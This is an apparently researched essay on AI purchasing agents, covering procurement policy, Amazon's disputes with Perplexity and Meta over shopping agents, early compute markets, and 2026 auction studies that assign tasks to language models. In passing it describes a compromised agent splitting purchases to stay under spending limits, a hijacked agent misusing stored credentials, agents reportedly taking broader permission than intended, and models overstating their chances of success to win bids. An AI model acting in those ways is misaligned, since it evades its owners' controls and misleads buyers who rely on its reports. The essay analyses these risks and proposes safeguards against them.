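The technology consultancy Thoughtworks argues that most companies have never made their purchasing decisions explicit enough for an agent to follow. Experienced employees know why a spending rule exists and when the company has made exceptions, but much of this knowledge was never written down. The rest is spread over contracts, risk registers and old correspondence. This is the kind of scattered knowledge Hayek described, though here it is all inside one firm. Suppose the policy lets an agent buy translations for up to $200 from any registered supplier.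 An experienced buyer would avoid a supplier that the company is about to sue, but an agent that has only the policy would not know to do so.

Rules about single purchases also miss the combined effect of several. Suppose the purchasing agent buys ten translations from the same seller over ten weeks, at $190 each, so every payment is within the $200 limit. In return for a small discount, each contract lets the seller keep the text for its glossary and gives it first refusal on the next job. By the end, the company has spent $1,900, the seller holds ten confidential reports, and switching to a rival would mean breaking a promise and losing the glossary. The company has ended up with a sole supplier without anyone there deciding to have one. Thoughtworks similarly says that ten permitted purchases might increase dependence on one supplier, expose sensitive data, create overlapping obligations,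 or set a precedent that limits later decisions.

A running total would catch the $1,900, and software could count purchases from each seller. Rights of first refusal and rights to keep a text are harder to catch because they aren't spending. AgentCap can forbid dangerous combinations of permissions, but only within one session, and purchases spread over ten weeks would normally fall in ten different sessions. To catch these commitments, someone would have to extract the terms of every contract and keep a record of them for use in the check. An attacker could use the same gap by having a compromised agent make many small purchases instead of one that exceeds the limit.

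Thoughtworks recommends tying each agent to a responsible owner, a business purpose, a budget, a class of sellers and an end date. An agent could buy cheap, well-defined digital services under fixed caps. A new supplier, a long contract, sensitive data or an unusual buying pattern would trigger a further check, and some irreversible actions would need a person's approval whatever they cost.

This is sensible, but it is a consultancy's proposal, and how well it works would depend on how often those triggers fire. The first purchase from any translator involves a new supplier, so a company that buys from many suppliers would send its managers frequent requests. The managers might soon approve these as automatically as Claude Code's users do. A monthly review of everything the agent has committed the company to might get more attention than ten separate prompts, and it would at least show the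 manager the total.

Employees can also grant more permission than they intend. In October 2026, according to ABC News, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as broader permission than was meant.

### Amazon against Comet

Suppose the translation job needs a $60 technical dictionary from Amazon. The company has an account there, its policy allows the purchase and the employee approves it. Amazon can still block the agent, as it has tried to do with agents from two companies.

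The first was Perplexity, an AI start-up whose Comet browser has an assistant that can shop in a user's Amazon account. Amazon reportedly asked Perplexity to stop using shopping agents about a year before the dispute became public. Perplexity agreed but later started again with Comet, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon blocks Perplexity from sending its AI agents to purchase goods* (2025).

Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and to stay on the public parts of the site, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). An agent usually identifies itself through the user-agent string, a line of text that a browser sends to name itself. Perplexity declined to use one that would have let Amazon recognise and block its assistant, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under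 the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law, and its Californian equivalent.

On 9 March 2026 a district judge barred Perplexity's assistant from Amazon customers' accounts, reasoning that Amazon had not authorised the access, whether or not its customers had. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, lifted the injunction on 4 August. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the court's reasoning depends on how data moves between the computers. The assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the user's machine and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. The user's machine carries out those instructions, and Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's. The court therefore held that the user accessed Amazon's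 computers, with the assistant as a tool. It distinguished an earlier case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, in which the defendant's own systems had caused messages to be sent directly on Facebook.

Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling took away website owners' control over access, according to EcomCrew's *Perplexity Just Won the Appeal Amazon’s Court Order Was Waiting On*. The court refused on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

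The ruling covers only the two anti-hacking laws and leaves open claims based on contract, including Amazon's terms of service. The judges were also deciding only whether Amazon was likely to win, and Cooley notes that they might have reached a different result if Perplexity's servers had contacted Amazon's directly. Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, this time relying on contract law and accusing Perplexity of having misled the appeals court. On 1 December a judge cut some of Amazon's claims but let those about the assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). No court has yet finally decided whether a customer's permission is enough.

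### Muse, Cloudflare and India's payment system

The August ruling weakened one legal argument against agents, but it didn't require Amazon to serve them. Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that can browse, book and buy, on 8 September 2026. Amazon began blocking it on 20 September, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Users saw a message that an "unauthorized AI agent" was violating Amazon's terms. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) lists Amazon's complaints: Meta had not told Amazon that Muse would visit, Muse did not identify itself, and it appeared to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had already said that passwords and payment details go into secure storage, where Muse can use them but can't see them.

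Muse may also be more exposed to an anti-hacking claim than Comet. Muse runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer, according to Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall*. If Meta hosts that machine, Meta's servers would contact Amazon's directly, which is the situation the Ninth Circuit did not rule on.

Other sites now refuse agents without anyone considering them individually. Cloudflare provides security and other infrastructure to a large part of the web. Since 15 September 2026, its default settings for new domains have blocked both agents and bots that collect training data on pages with advertisements, while letting search crawlers in. Owners can change this, according to the Indian newspaper Business Standard, but many people leave defaults alone. A small translation firm with advertisements on its site could turn away the purchasing agent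 without knowing it had lost a customer.

The National Payments Corporation of India, which runs the country's instant payment system, UPI, has paused a planned protocol that would let agents make small payments without the user approving each one. The pause gives it time to work on regulatory clearance, user protection and who is liable when an agent goes wrong. Business Standard reports that it is also working on a registry to verify and monitor the agents that make payments. The pause would stop a purchase even if the buyer and the shop both wanted it.

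### Are platforms protecting customers or themselves?

Critics object that permissions let established companies shut out rivals. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* reports that Perplexity made this argument in court and also said Amazon wanted to block Comet because agents "don't have eyeballs" to see its advertising. Advertising brings Amazon $68.6 billion a year, nearly a tenth of its revenue. Amazon also has its own shopping agents, including Alexa for Shopping and Buy for Me.

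The best evidence for the objection comes from Amazon's talks with Meta about ending the block. *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade* (Herrera, 2026) reports that the two main issues are advertising and search results. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has said that outside agents would have to offer a "fair exchange of value". If Amazon were mainly worried about stored passwords, the talks would probably focus on how Muse handles them. How Muse would connect to the store is one of the issues, but apparently not one of the main two. Cloudflare's default also looks commercial, since an agent is no more dangerous on a page with advertisements than on one without. It is reasonable for a site to protect its advertising income, though it could charge agents instead of refusing them.

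Amazon's security argument still has some merit. If a site can't tell an agent from its customer, it can't set different limits for each or work out afterwards which of them placed an order. Meta's secure storage keeps Muse from leaking a password, but the confused deputy problem remains, because a hijacked Muse can still use the password to log in and buy things on an attacker's behalf. Meta says that Muse asks for confirmation before sensitive actions and that a monitoring agent called Sentinel approves whatever Muse sends online. The confirmations will give less protection if Muse's users respond to them the way Claude Code's users do.

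Agents also handle data that neither the user nor the shop can easily track. In November 2026, Comet users sued Perplexity, alleging that the browser kept collecting their browsing histories after they had opted out, according to *Perplexity AI Misled Comet Users On Privacy, Suit Says* (Kim, 2026). The allegation is unproven. However, the appeals court found Amazon's cybersecurity concerns about Comet unconvincing, though it ruled on an early record and did not consider Muse.

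These concerns justify requiring agents to identify themselves, and perhaps to pass extra checks before they log in or pay, but not excluding agents that meet those conditions. Amazon's terms go further by restricting agents that identify themselves to public pages, so they can't use a customer's account to buy anything. This gives developers a reason to hide their agents, which gives Amazon a better argument for blocking them. Amazon's separate policy for agents that access its services for sellers requires them to identify themselves, which helps with security, and to stop when Amazon asks, which leaves Amazon with a veto.

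Better identification of agents would make it easier to tell whether a platform refuses them for security or for other reasons. Anyone can copy a user-agent string, but a cryptographic signature, such as the Web Bot Auth signatures that Cloudflare accepts, is much harder to fake. If a platform published its security conditions and still refused a verified agent that met them, security would be a poor explanation for the refusal.

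Amazon's refusal matters less if shoppers can go elsewhere. Meta has announced connections between Muse and Walmart, Best Buy, Sephora and Wayfair that let each shop decide what the agent may see and do. The company that needs a dictionary could probably buy it from another shop, but a seller whose customers are all on Amazon has fewer choices. An agent maker's size also matters. More than 10 million people had set up Muse by October, and Herrera reports that any deal will probably need approval from the chief executives of both companies. A small firm with a better purchasing agent is unlikely to get negotiations at that level, so it depends much more on platforms publishing conditions that any agent can meet.

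## Markets for computing before language models

Amazon may eventually put a price on access to its store, since Jassy wants outside shopping agents to offer something in exchange. Programmers have been putting prices on the use of computers since the 1960s, when people had to compete for scarce machine time. Most of the markets they built were experiments, and the largest stopped taking bids in 2017. Some of the reasons for this would also apply to a market of software agents, but others depended on one organisation owning everything.

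### Rent, rising bids and stored results

Miller and Drexler's *Markets and Computation* (1988) gave the fullest early design. In it, the owners of memory and processors charge programs for using them. Each program passes its costs on to the program or person it serves, and can add a royalty for its author, so the final user pays for everything. If that user also owns the machine and collects the royalties, they are paying themselves. The payments then take some processing and provide only information about which resources are scarce.

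Programs can use that information to make decisions that an operating system would otherwise make by a general rule. Suppose a translation agent often translates the same legal clause and has to decide whether to store the result. If storage costs *s* per hour, customers ask for the clause *r* times an hour, and translating it again costs *c*, the agent should store it when

*s < r × c*.

Suppose storage costs 2 cents an hour, each translation costs 1 cent, and customers request the clause five times an hour. Storing the translated clause saves 5 cents an hour in translation, so the agent keeps it. If other programs need memory and the rent rises to 6 cents, the agent should delete it. If processor time then becomes more expensive too, and each translation costs 3 cents, storing the clause saves 15 cents an hour and is worthwhile again. The agent doesn't need to know why either price changed,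 much as Hayek's users of tin don't need to know why tin has become scarce. It does have to estimate how often customers will request the clause, which it can't learn from the prices.

In an auction for processor time, a waiting program can't raise its own bid because it isn't running. Miller and Drexler's companion paper, *Incentive Engineering*, solves this with bids that rise automatically. Suppose program A bids 10 cents for the next slice of time, rising by 1 cent a second, while program B starts at zero and rises by 3 cents a second. B overtakes A after five seconds. If the processor becomes free after eight, B's bid is 24 cents and A's is 18, so B runs and pays 18. Because the winner pays the runner-up's bid (a second-price auction), B gains nothing by guessing what A will offer and bidding slightly more. A rising bid eventually wins, provided the market price stays within bounds and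 the program has enough money.

Programs pay rent for the memory they occupy, using retainers they charge to the programs that rely on them. A program that nobody uses has no income, so the owner of the memory evicts it. Operating systems and programming languages already clear out unused data, but they have trouble when it is spread over several companies' machines. Unused pieces may form a loop in which each keeps the next from being deleted, and no company can see the whole loop. If the pieces must pay rent, the loop runs out of money because it has no outside income. One weakness of the scheme is that when several programs rely on the same one, each would prefer to let the others pay the retainer.

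### Firms inside the market

Coase had argued that firms exist because using a market has costs. Miller and Drexler applied much the same reasoning to software, so they didn't expect every program to trade with every other. For the smallest transactions, even simple bookkeeping would cost more than it saved. For somewhat larger ones, keeping accounts could help with planning, but negotiation would still be too expensive. If negotiating costs a tenth of a cent and finds a supplier who is 5% cheaper, it pays only on transactions worth more than 2 cents.

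They therefore expected small programs to group together into "firms" that were centrally directed and traded with one another, and left competition to determine the firms' size. This is sensible, but it makes the proposal hard to refute, because a few gigantic firms with hardly any trade between programs would fit it too.

### Bids without payment

Some early systems used market procedures without payment. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes a way for programs on a network to share work. A program that has a task to assign acts as its manager and announces the task, who is eligible, what a bid should contain and when bidding closes. Idle programs compare announcements and bid on one, and the manager awards the contract. The winner can split the task and become a manager itself.

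Smith's example was a simulated network of sensors that mapped vehicle traffic. A manager with no sensors of its own asked for signals from a particular area, sensors there replied with their positions and types, and the manager chose a set that covered the area. The bids contained no prices. Smith argued that even a numerical priority for each task would be inadequate, because programs may disagree about what is important, and importance has more than one dimension. A price alone is also inadequate in a translator's bid, since a client can't tell from a price of $45 whether the translator knows Korean contract law. But Smith's sensors were cooperating, so the manager didn't have to guard against dishonest bids, whereas a translator competing for a fee might well exaggerate.

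A later system, Enterprise, used similar bidding to share jobs among workstations, with each machine bidding its estimated completion time. In simulations, this was much faster than running each job on its home machine, but that was a weak baseline because it involved no sharing. Enterprise had no prices, so a user couldn't choose a slow, cheap machine for a job that wasn't urgent.

*A Market-Oriented Programming Environment and its Application to Distributed Multicommodity Flow Problems* (Wellman, 1993) uses prices purely as a method of calculation. Its prototype, WALRAS, solves a planning problem, such as how to route shipments through a transport network, by setting up an artificial economy. The programmer decides what the goods are and which programs produce or consume them. Each program reports how much of a good it would buy or sell at every possible price, and an auction for that good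 finds the price at which the two balance. A new price for one good may change how much of another the programs would buy or sell, so the auctions repeat until prices stop changing, and the resulting quantities are the plan.

Under standard economic assumptions, no program could then do better without making another worse off. Wellman's guarantee that the auctions settle holds only if a rise in one price never reduces demand for other goods. Computing resources often break this condition, because a program that can't afford processors has no use for the memory that goes with them. WALRAS also relies on programs taking prices as given instead of trying to influence them. That is easy to arrange when one person writes all the programs, but another company's purchasing agent will try to get a better deal.

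### Budgets inside one organisation

In Ivan Sutherland's 1968 auction, which people ran by hand, users bid for blocks of time on a PDP-1, a computer that only one person could use at a time. The price rose and fell with demand, but the organisation could still give important projects better access by giving their users more to bid with.

Xerox researchers automated the idea with *Spawn* (Waldspurger, Hogg and colleagues, 1992), which sold time on idle workstations through second-price auctions, typically in one-minute slices. Administrators decided how quickly each user received funds, and users could earn more by selling time on their own machines. Money served as a measure of priority. In one test, a task with 70% of the funding got about 60% of the machines' time.

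Spawn completed about 90% of the work that the same machines could have done without it. Most of the loss came from diagnostic records and a shared file server, not from the bidding. Using two-minute time slices reduced the loss to 7.6%. The tests on real machines used at most a dozen workstations and one kind of calculation, which was easy to divide into independent parts.

The prices were less satisfactory. Waldspurger and colleagues studied a single repeated auction with three bidders, who received $1, $2 and $3 per round. The average price was $6, as it had to be if the bidders eventually spent everything they received, but individual prices swung between $3 and $8. They therefore suggested replacing the auction with a rule that divides the processor's time in proportion to funding, so these bidders would get a sixth, a third and a half. Each bidder gets roughly the same share in the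 long run as it would in the auction, the price is stable and nobody has to send a bid. This works because each bidder wanted more of the same thing and offered whatever it had, so the administrators' budgets had already determined the result and the bids added no information.

Google's experiment in 2009 was different because its bidders knew things the company didn't. *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (Stokely, Winget and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google gave engineering teams "budget dollars" to buy and sell long-term rights to processors, memory and disk in its clusters of machines. A team could ask for a bundle in cluster A or an equivalent one in cluster B, and state the most it would pay for either.

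Suppose a team will pay up to $100, and the bundle costs $60 in A and $80 in B. The auction software first counts the team's bid as demand for A. It then raises the price of any resource with more demand than supply, and if the bundle's price in A reaches $85, it switches the team to B. If both prices go above $100, the team gets nothing. The auction ends when demand no longer exceeds supply for any resource, and all winners pay the same price per unit. With about 100 bidders and 100 resources, the computation took a few minutes.

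Over six auctions, prices rose in crowded clusters, and several large teams sold their space there and moved. Others paid a large premium to stay, apparently because moving their software would have been expensive. This is the best evidence from any of these markets for Hayek's argument, because the teams knew what a move would cost them and a central planner would have had to find out. *Markets are Dead, Long Live Markets* points out that users who set their own priority will always ask for the highest, so a planner could not rely on asking them. With a fixed budget, a team that overstates its need in one cluster has less to spend elsewhere.

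It is harder to tell how much of the improvement came from the bidding. Google set a high starting price in crowded clusters and a low one in empty clusters, which would have encouraged teams to move even without an auction. Stokely and colleagues report much better use of the machines than under the old manual quotas, but they don't compare the auction with fixed prices that differed between clusters. Some teams also learned to profit from price differences between one auction and the next. Google then worked on a budgeting process to discourage hoarding.

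### Strangers and real money

In the late 1990s a group at Dartmouth College worked on mobile agents, programs that travel from one computer to another to do their work. *Economic Markets as a Means of Open Mobile-Agent Systems* (Bredin, Kotz and Rus, 1999) proposed that visiting agents pay for processor time, which would give a computer's owner a reason to let strangers' agents in. The owner would share the income among local users, who could spend it on sending out their own agents.

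Two of the difficulties they raised are still relevant. An agent's money is data, and the host may be able to read the memory where the agent keeps it. The host also has to decide how finely to charge. Counting every instruction would add too much overhead, while a flat fee makes light users pay for service they don't need. In simulations, Bredin, Kotz and Rus (1999) had agents plan a route through several hosts and divide a fixed budget among them to finish as quickly as possible. The work ended in about 2003, according to the D'Agents Project's *D'Agents Research and Applications*, before the approach could spread.

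Amazon ran the only large public test of such a market with real money. From December 2009, customers could bid for its idle servers, known as spot instances, which usually cost 50% to 90% less than the normal price. *The Price is (Not) Right* (Irwin, Shenoy and colleagues) explains how the market appears to have worked. Customers kept a server for as long as their bid was at least the current price, which was the lowest winning bid. Suppose Amazon has three idle servers and the highest bids are 10, 8 and 5 cents an hour. All three customers pay 5 cents. If a new customer bids 9, the 5-cent bidder loses their server and the price rises to 8. If someone then rents one of the servers at the normal price, only two are left, so the price rises to 9 and the 8-cent bidder loses their server too.

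Amazon's promise to bidders therefore forced the price to follow every change in supply and demand. The price could rise to ten times the normal one, according to InfoQ (2018). In November 2017 Amazon made bidding unnecessary, and AWS's *Amazon EC2 Spot introduces new pricing model* (2017) presented the change as a simplification for customers, who would no longer need to understand bidding. Amazon now sets the prices itself, and they change over days and weeks, according to Chelupati and Pary's *New Amazon EC2 Spot pricing model*.

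Irwin and colleagues think volatility was the likely reason for the change. They also point out that under the old rules, skilled users could bid more for a more reliable server and use past prices to estimate how often a given bid would lead to an interruption. Now Amazon can take a server back even when the customer is willing to pay more than the current price.

Amazon was the only seller in the spot market, so it could raise the price by offering fewer servers. Some researchers also found signs of a hidden minimum price. Google and Microsoft chose fixed prices for similar servers. Bidding hasn't disappeared entirely. Rackspace's *History of Spot Instances* describes the company's own return to auctions in 2024, though Rackspace is promoting its own product.

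### Why bidding stayed rare

| Market | What had a price | Who paid | How far it got |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sutherland's auction (1968) | Time on one computer | Users, from allotted budgets | One machine, with bids taken by hand |
| Contract net (1980) | Nothing | Nobody | Simulation; Enterprise used similar bidding |
| Spawn (1992) | Time on idle workstations | Users, from allotted or earned funds | Experiment |
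| WALRAS (1993) | Goods in an artificial economy | Nobody | Prototype |
| Dartmouth's mobile agents (late 1990s) | Processor time on other people's machines | Agents' users | Research project, ended about 2003 |
| Google's auction (2009) | Processors, memory and disk | Teams, from internal budgets | Six experimental auctions |
| Amazon's spot market (2009) | Idle servers | Customers, in real money | Bidding ended in 2017; spot servers remain |

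In 1988, Miller and Drexler gave several reasons why nobody was already using markets for computing. They said that better programming tools had let small groups who trusted each other build ever larger systems, so markets weren't urgently needed. Small systems also couldn't justify the overhead of a market, and the big computer networks were mostly academic. They expected markets to become worthwhile as systems grew. Systems have grown enormously since then, and companies do buy computing from each other, but mostly at prices the seller sets, so growth alone was evidently not enough to produce the markets they expected.

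Accounting overhead turned out to be a smaller obstacle than it seemed, at least for large jobs. Spawn's bidding added little overhead at one-minute slices, and Google's auctions covered resources that teams would hold for a long time. A few cents of negotiation is a small addition to the price of a $120 translation, but a dictionary lookup that costs a thousandth of a cent would need a posted price or a subscription instead. Bids may also cost more than they used to, because a language-model agent might have to read much of a job before it can set a price.

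Unpredictable prices are still a problem. A company that gives its purchasing agent $200 wants to know roughly what that will buy. Amazon dropped bidding from its spot market even though researchers had written many programs to bid on customers' behalf, which could track changing prices more persistently than a person can. A translation market could avoid the worst of this unpredictability by fixing the price of each job when the buyer awards it, so that a later bid can't interrupt work in progress.

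Common ownership probably explains the most. When one company owns the machines and the programs, it can decide who gets what, and there is no conflict for prices to settle. Google's teams are a partial exception because they had private knowledge and competing needs. The explanation also covers the agents at many companies. If an orchestrator and five helpers run on the same model and have access to the same files, their bids would reveal little new information. The explanation doesn't apply when agents have different owners, since the purchasing agent can't order another company's translator to do anything.

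Programs with different owners also bring problems that most of these experiments avoided. Smith's programs cooperated, and Wellman's didn't try to influence prices. Waldspurger and colleagues did not try to protect Spawn from users who forged money or cheated. Amazon's customers were strangers, but they dealt with a single seller that ran the auction and controlled the machines. None of these markets shows how bidding would work among many buyers and sellers who might lie about the quality of their work.

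Cheap hardware also reduced the incentive to build these markets. If a faster machine costs less than a week of a programmer's time, few people will spend that week writing code to bid for memory. This objection is weaker for agents that sell finished work, because the difference between a $45 translation and a $120 one justifies some effort, and a language model can write much of the bidding code. But the objection could apply again if agents' work also becomes cheap. A buyer who can get a translation for 2 cents might do better to order three and compare them than to hold an auction.

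## Auctions that assign work to language-model agents

During 2026, several research groups had language-model agents bid for a task before any of them did it. A buyer could instead have several agents do the same task, but would then have to work out which result is best, and many jobs are too expensive to do more than once. The compute markets of earlier decades mostly sold machine time, which differs little from one server to another. An agent that wins a translation job, however, may do it badly, so its bid is useful only if it can predict how well it will do.

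### What a bid can add

*MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) sets out a simple model of when bidding helps. Suppose a completed task is worth $10 to the buyer. A cheap agent costs $1 per attempt and a strong one costs $4. Of the tasks, 10% can be solved only by the cheap agent, 30% only by the strong one, 50% by either, and 10% by neither.

In the model, each agent knows whether it can do a given task and bids only if it can. The buyer takes the lowest bid. The cheap agent therefore does 60% of the tasks and gains $9 on each, after its costs. The strong agent does 30% and gains $6 on each, and nobody attempts the rest. The average gain per task is

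0.6 × $9 + 0.3 × $6 = $7.20.

The price only settles how the buyer and the agent divide this gain. Other ways of assigning the same tasks do worse, with one exception:

| Rule | Tasks solved | Average cost | Gain per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always use the cheap agent | 60% | $1.00 | $5.00 |
| Always use the strong agent | 80% | $4.00 | $4.00 |
| Use both at once | 90% | $5.00 | $4.00 |
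| Try the cheap agent, then the strong one if it fails | 90% | $2.60 | $6.40 |
| Market in which agents know what they can do | 90% | $1.80 | $7.20 |
| Central router with the same knowledge | 90% | $1.80 | $7.20 |

Fradkin and Krishnan compare the market only with the first three rules. Trying the cheap agent first captures much of the market's advantage, but the buyer needs a way to check the work. Checking is easy for a program that comes with tests but hard for a translation from a language the buyer can't read.

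A central router with information about which agents could do each task would also reach $7.20, so bidding helps only if the agents have information the router lacks. Strange Loop Canon's *Agent, Know Thyself! (and bid accordingly)*, a companion post to the paper, suggests that on a narrow interpretation this private information could be the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. But a model can't necessarily use its weights to predict which tasks it will fail. Fradkin and Krishnan also give a better reason to expect private information, which is that an agent consists of a model plus its tools, instructions and data. If another company owns the agent, the buyer may know little about these.

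### The break-even bid

Agents are rarely certain that they can do a job, so a bid has to allow for failure. Suppose an agent receives its bid *b* if it succeeds and pays a penalty if it fails, and has to cover its costs either way. If its chance of success is *p*, its expected profit is

*p × b − cost − penalty × (1 − p)*.

Setting this to zero gives the lowest bid at which the agent doesn't expect to lose money:

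*b = (cost + penalty × (1 − p)) / p*.

For example, two translation agents each spend $1 on a job and owe $2 if they fail. The first succeeds 80% of the time and knows it, so its break-even bid is ($1 + $0.40) / 0.8 = $1.75. The second succeeds only half the time, so its break-even bid would be $4, but it believes its chance is 90%. It therefore bids ($1 + $0.20) / 0.9 = $1.33 and wins.

If the winner receives the runner-up's bid, the second agent earns $1.75 whenever it succeeds. It expects a profit of about 38 cents per job but loses about $1.13. The buyer's chance of getting a usable translation also falls from 80% to 50%. Adding bidders can make this worse, since the lowest bid tends to come from whichever agent most overestimates itself, an effect auction theorists call the winner's curse.

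### How well six models predicted their own success

Fradkin and Krishnan tested six models on 93 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bugs in open-source Python projects with tests that check each repair. Before each task, a model read the problem and estimated its chance of solving it in one attempt and how many tokens (pieces of text) it would use. The researchers then compared these estimates with the models' actual results.

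They then put the estimates into the break-even formula, with a $2 penalty for failure. In each simulated auction, a single model won if it bid below a maximum price drawn at random between zero and $1, so the models never bid against each other.

| Model | Average stated chance | Tasks solved | Auctions won | Profit per task | Profit with perfect foresight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
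| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 28.2% | $0.080 | $0.260 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 29.3% | $0.064 | $0.288 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 84.6% | $0.303 | $0.391 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 5.4% | $0.006 | $0.385 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 5.3% | $0.007 | $0.227 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 21.6% | $0.050 | $0.375 |

Gemini won about sixteen times as many auctions as GPT-5.2, though both solved the same share of tasks, because Gemini was more confident that it would succeed. The size of the gap also depends on the penalty for failure. With a $2 penalty and no price above $1, a model that gives itself less than a two-thirds chance of success can't win at any price. A smaller penalty would have let GPT-5.2 take more work. Fradkin and Krishnan don't report a full test of other penalties or price ranges, so the profits are less informative than the forecasts.

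All six models underestimated how many tokens they would use. Gemini typically guessed about 1,800 and used about 56,000. Only the two Claude models' stated chances of success earned a better Brier score than giving the average success rate for every task. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure).

A second test gave each model a short summary of its own record on the other tasks, including its success rate and how over- or underconfident it had been. The average stated chance of success rose from 72.7% to 80.6%, close to the actual rate of 79.0%. But average profit fell from 8.5 to 8.2 cents per task, and the forecasts still did a little worse than the constant guess.

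An agent can be perfectly calibrated and still submit bids that contain nothing a router couldn't learn from its record. This happens, for example, if it gives a 79% chance for every task and succeeds 79% of the time. To improve on a router, an agent has to predict which tasks it is likely to fail, and these models mostly didn't. They were recent when the paper came out in April 2026, and newer models may predict their own failures better.

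### The same workers, with bids or with a router

Fradkin and Krishnan also ran a live trial on 50 of the tasks. Each of the six models submitted a requested payment and an estimate of its chance of success. A program combined these with the expected cost and a penalty for failure to score each model, then gave the task to the model with the best score. If the repair failed, a different model made a second attempt.

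| Arrangement | Tasks solved out of 50 |
| --- | --- |
| Market with six models | 29 |
| GPT-5.2 alone, with two attempts | 24 |
| The same market, run again | 23 |
| Central router with the same six models | 27 |
| Market in which each model sees its past record | 28 |

The central router was a single request to GPT-5.2-pro, which read the tasks, the expected costs and summaries of each model's reputation, and then assigned the work. With this router, the models solved 27 tasks, compared with 29 in the first market run and 23 in the second. The two market runs differed only by chance, such as in which bids the models made. Since the same market can score 29 or 23, a score of 27 or 28 can't show that another arrangement is better or worse. By a rough calculation, reliably detecting a difference of four tasks in 50 would take several hundred tasks.

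The researchers think the market outperformed GPT-5.2 alone mainly because it had six different models, which a router can use equally well. They attribute the weaker second run mostly to Gemini, which won a lot of work with confident bids and then did it badly. Being able to run tests and revise repairs mattered more than how the models got the work. GPT-5.2 alone solved 37 of the 50 tasks when it could do both, which the trial didn't allow.

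Strange Loop Canon's *Why Coase needs Hayek* reports a later experiment by one of the authors, in which having a top model manage other models cost four times as much as letting them compete, and produced worse results. However, a top model is an expensive way to assign work centrally, and a small program that picks a model based on past results wouldn't cost as much.

### Correcting the bids

If agents can't accurately judge their own ability, the auctioneer can correct their estimates. *Agora* (Zhou, Leonardis and Feng, 2026) splits questions into steps and auctions each step between two models. It adjusts each model's stated confidence using that model's record on similar questions, then subtracts a charge for the model's cost. For one model, the correction reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 22 percentage points to 2.

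| Benchmark | Better single model | Auction with raw confidence | Auction with corrected confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.5% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 68.1% | 67.5% | 71.9% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 44.2% | 42.3% | 44.4% |
| SPIQA (questions about scientific papers) | 48.2% | 46.9% | 56.9% |
| MathVision (mathematics with pictures) | 53.3% | 49.3% | 55.3% |

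With raw confidence, the auction did worse than using the better model alone on four of the five benchmarks. With corrected confidence, it did better on all five, although AIME has only 30 problems and the gain on SciCode was tiny. The largest gain was on SPIQA, where one model was better at finding the right passage and the other at reasoning about it. This fits the $10 example, in which an informed choice of agent helps because each agent can do some tasks that the other can't.

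The auction itself contributed less than the table suggests. On MMLU-Pro, half of the 3.8-point gain came from splitting the questions into steps. Another 1.2 points depended on telling the system the right answer after each question, which a real buyer usually couldn't do. Prices hardly mattered, because cost was used only to break ties in the setting that produced these results. Agora's results therefore support asking models how confident they are, and treating their answers with caution, more than they support using a market.

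Agents with different owners also have a reason to lie. The auction in *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* (Chen, Xin and colleagues, 2026) makes lying unprofitable by tying payment to the result. Each agent's score is the value of the task multiplied by the agent's stated chance of success, minus its cost, and the highest score wins. The winner receives the task's value minus the runner-up's score if the buyer accepts the work, and pays the runner-up's score if the buyer rejects it.

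Suppose a translation is worth $10. The first agent has an 80% chance of success and costs of $2, so it scores 0.8 × $10 − $2 = $6. The second has a 50% chance and costs of $1, so it scores $4. The first wins and pays the second's score, which leaves an expected profit of 0.8 × $10 − $4 − $2 = $2. If the second agent claims a 90% chance, it scores $8, wins and pays the first's score. Its expected profit is then 0.5 × $10 − $6 − $1 = −$2, which is worse than the $0 it would get by reporting its true chance and losing.

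This removes the reward for lying but doesn't help when an agent sincerely believes the 90%. Winners also have to keep money in reserve because they may owe some. Because payment depends on the buyer's evaluation, agents have to predict what the buyer will accept, which may differ from what is correct. Chen and colleagues allow for mistakes on both sides and limit how much value those mistakes can destroy. In their tests, the auction offered a better trade-off between cost and performance than central routers.

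Another solution is to ask agents only about what they are likely to know. *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (2026) proposes a platform on which model providers bid their average cost of answering a query. A provider can estimate this cost from its own bills, whereas a model has no comparable record for a task it hasn't tried. The platform finds the cheapest provider that meets the user's quality standard and pays it the second-lowest bid among those that qualify, as in other second-price auctions. Winners' margins ranged from 10% to 71%, depending on the task and the standard, which suggests that a single fixed price suits few tasks.

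### Bidding with plans

In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions*, Alazraki, Shen and colleagues (2026) ask agents for a plan instead of a price. They used four versions of the Qwen3 model, with prices from 5 to 36 cents per million tokens. The smallest model nearly matched the largest on tasks that take a person a few seconds, but its success rate was about a fifth of the largest model's on the hardest tasks, which take a person up to an hour.

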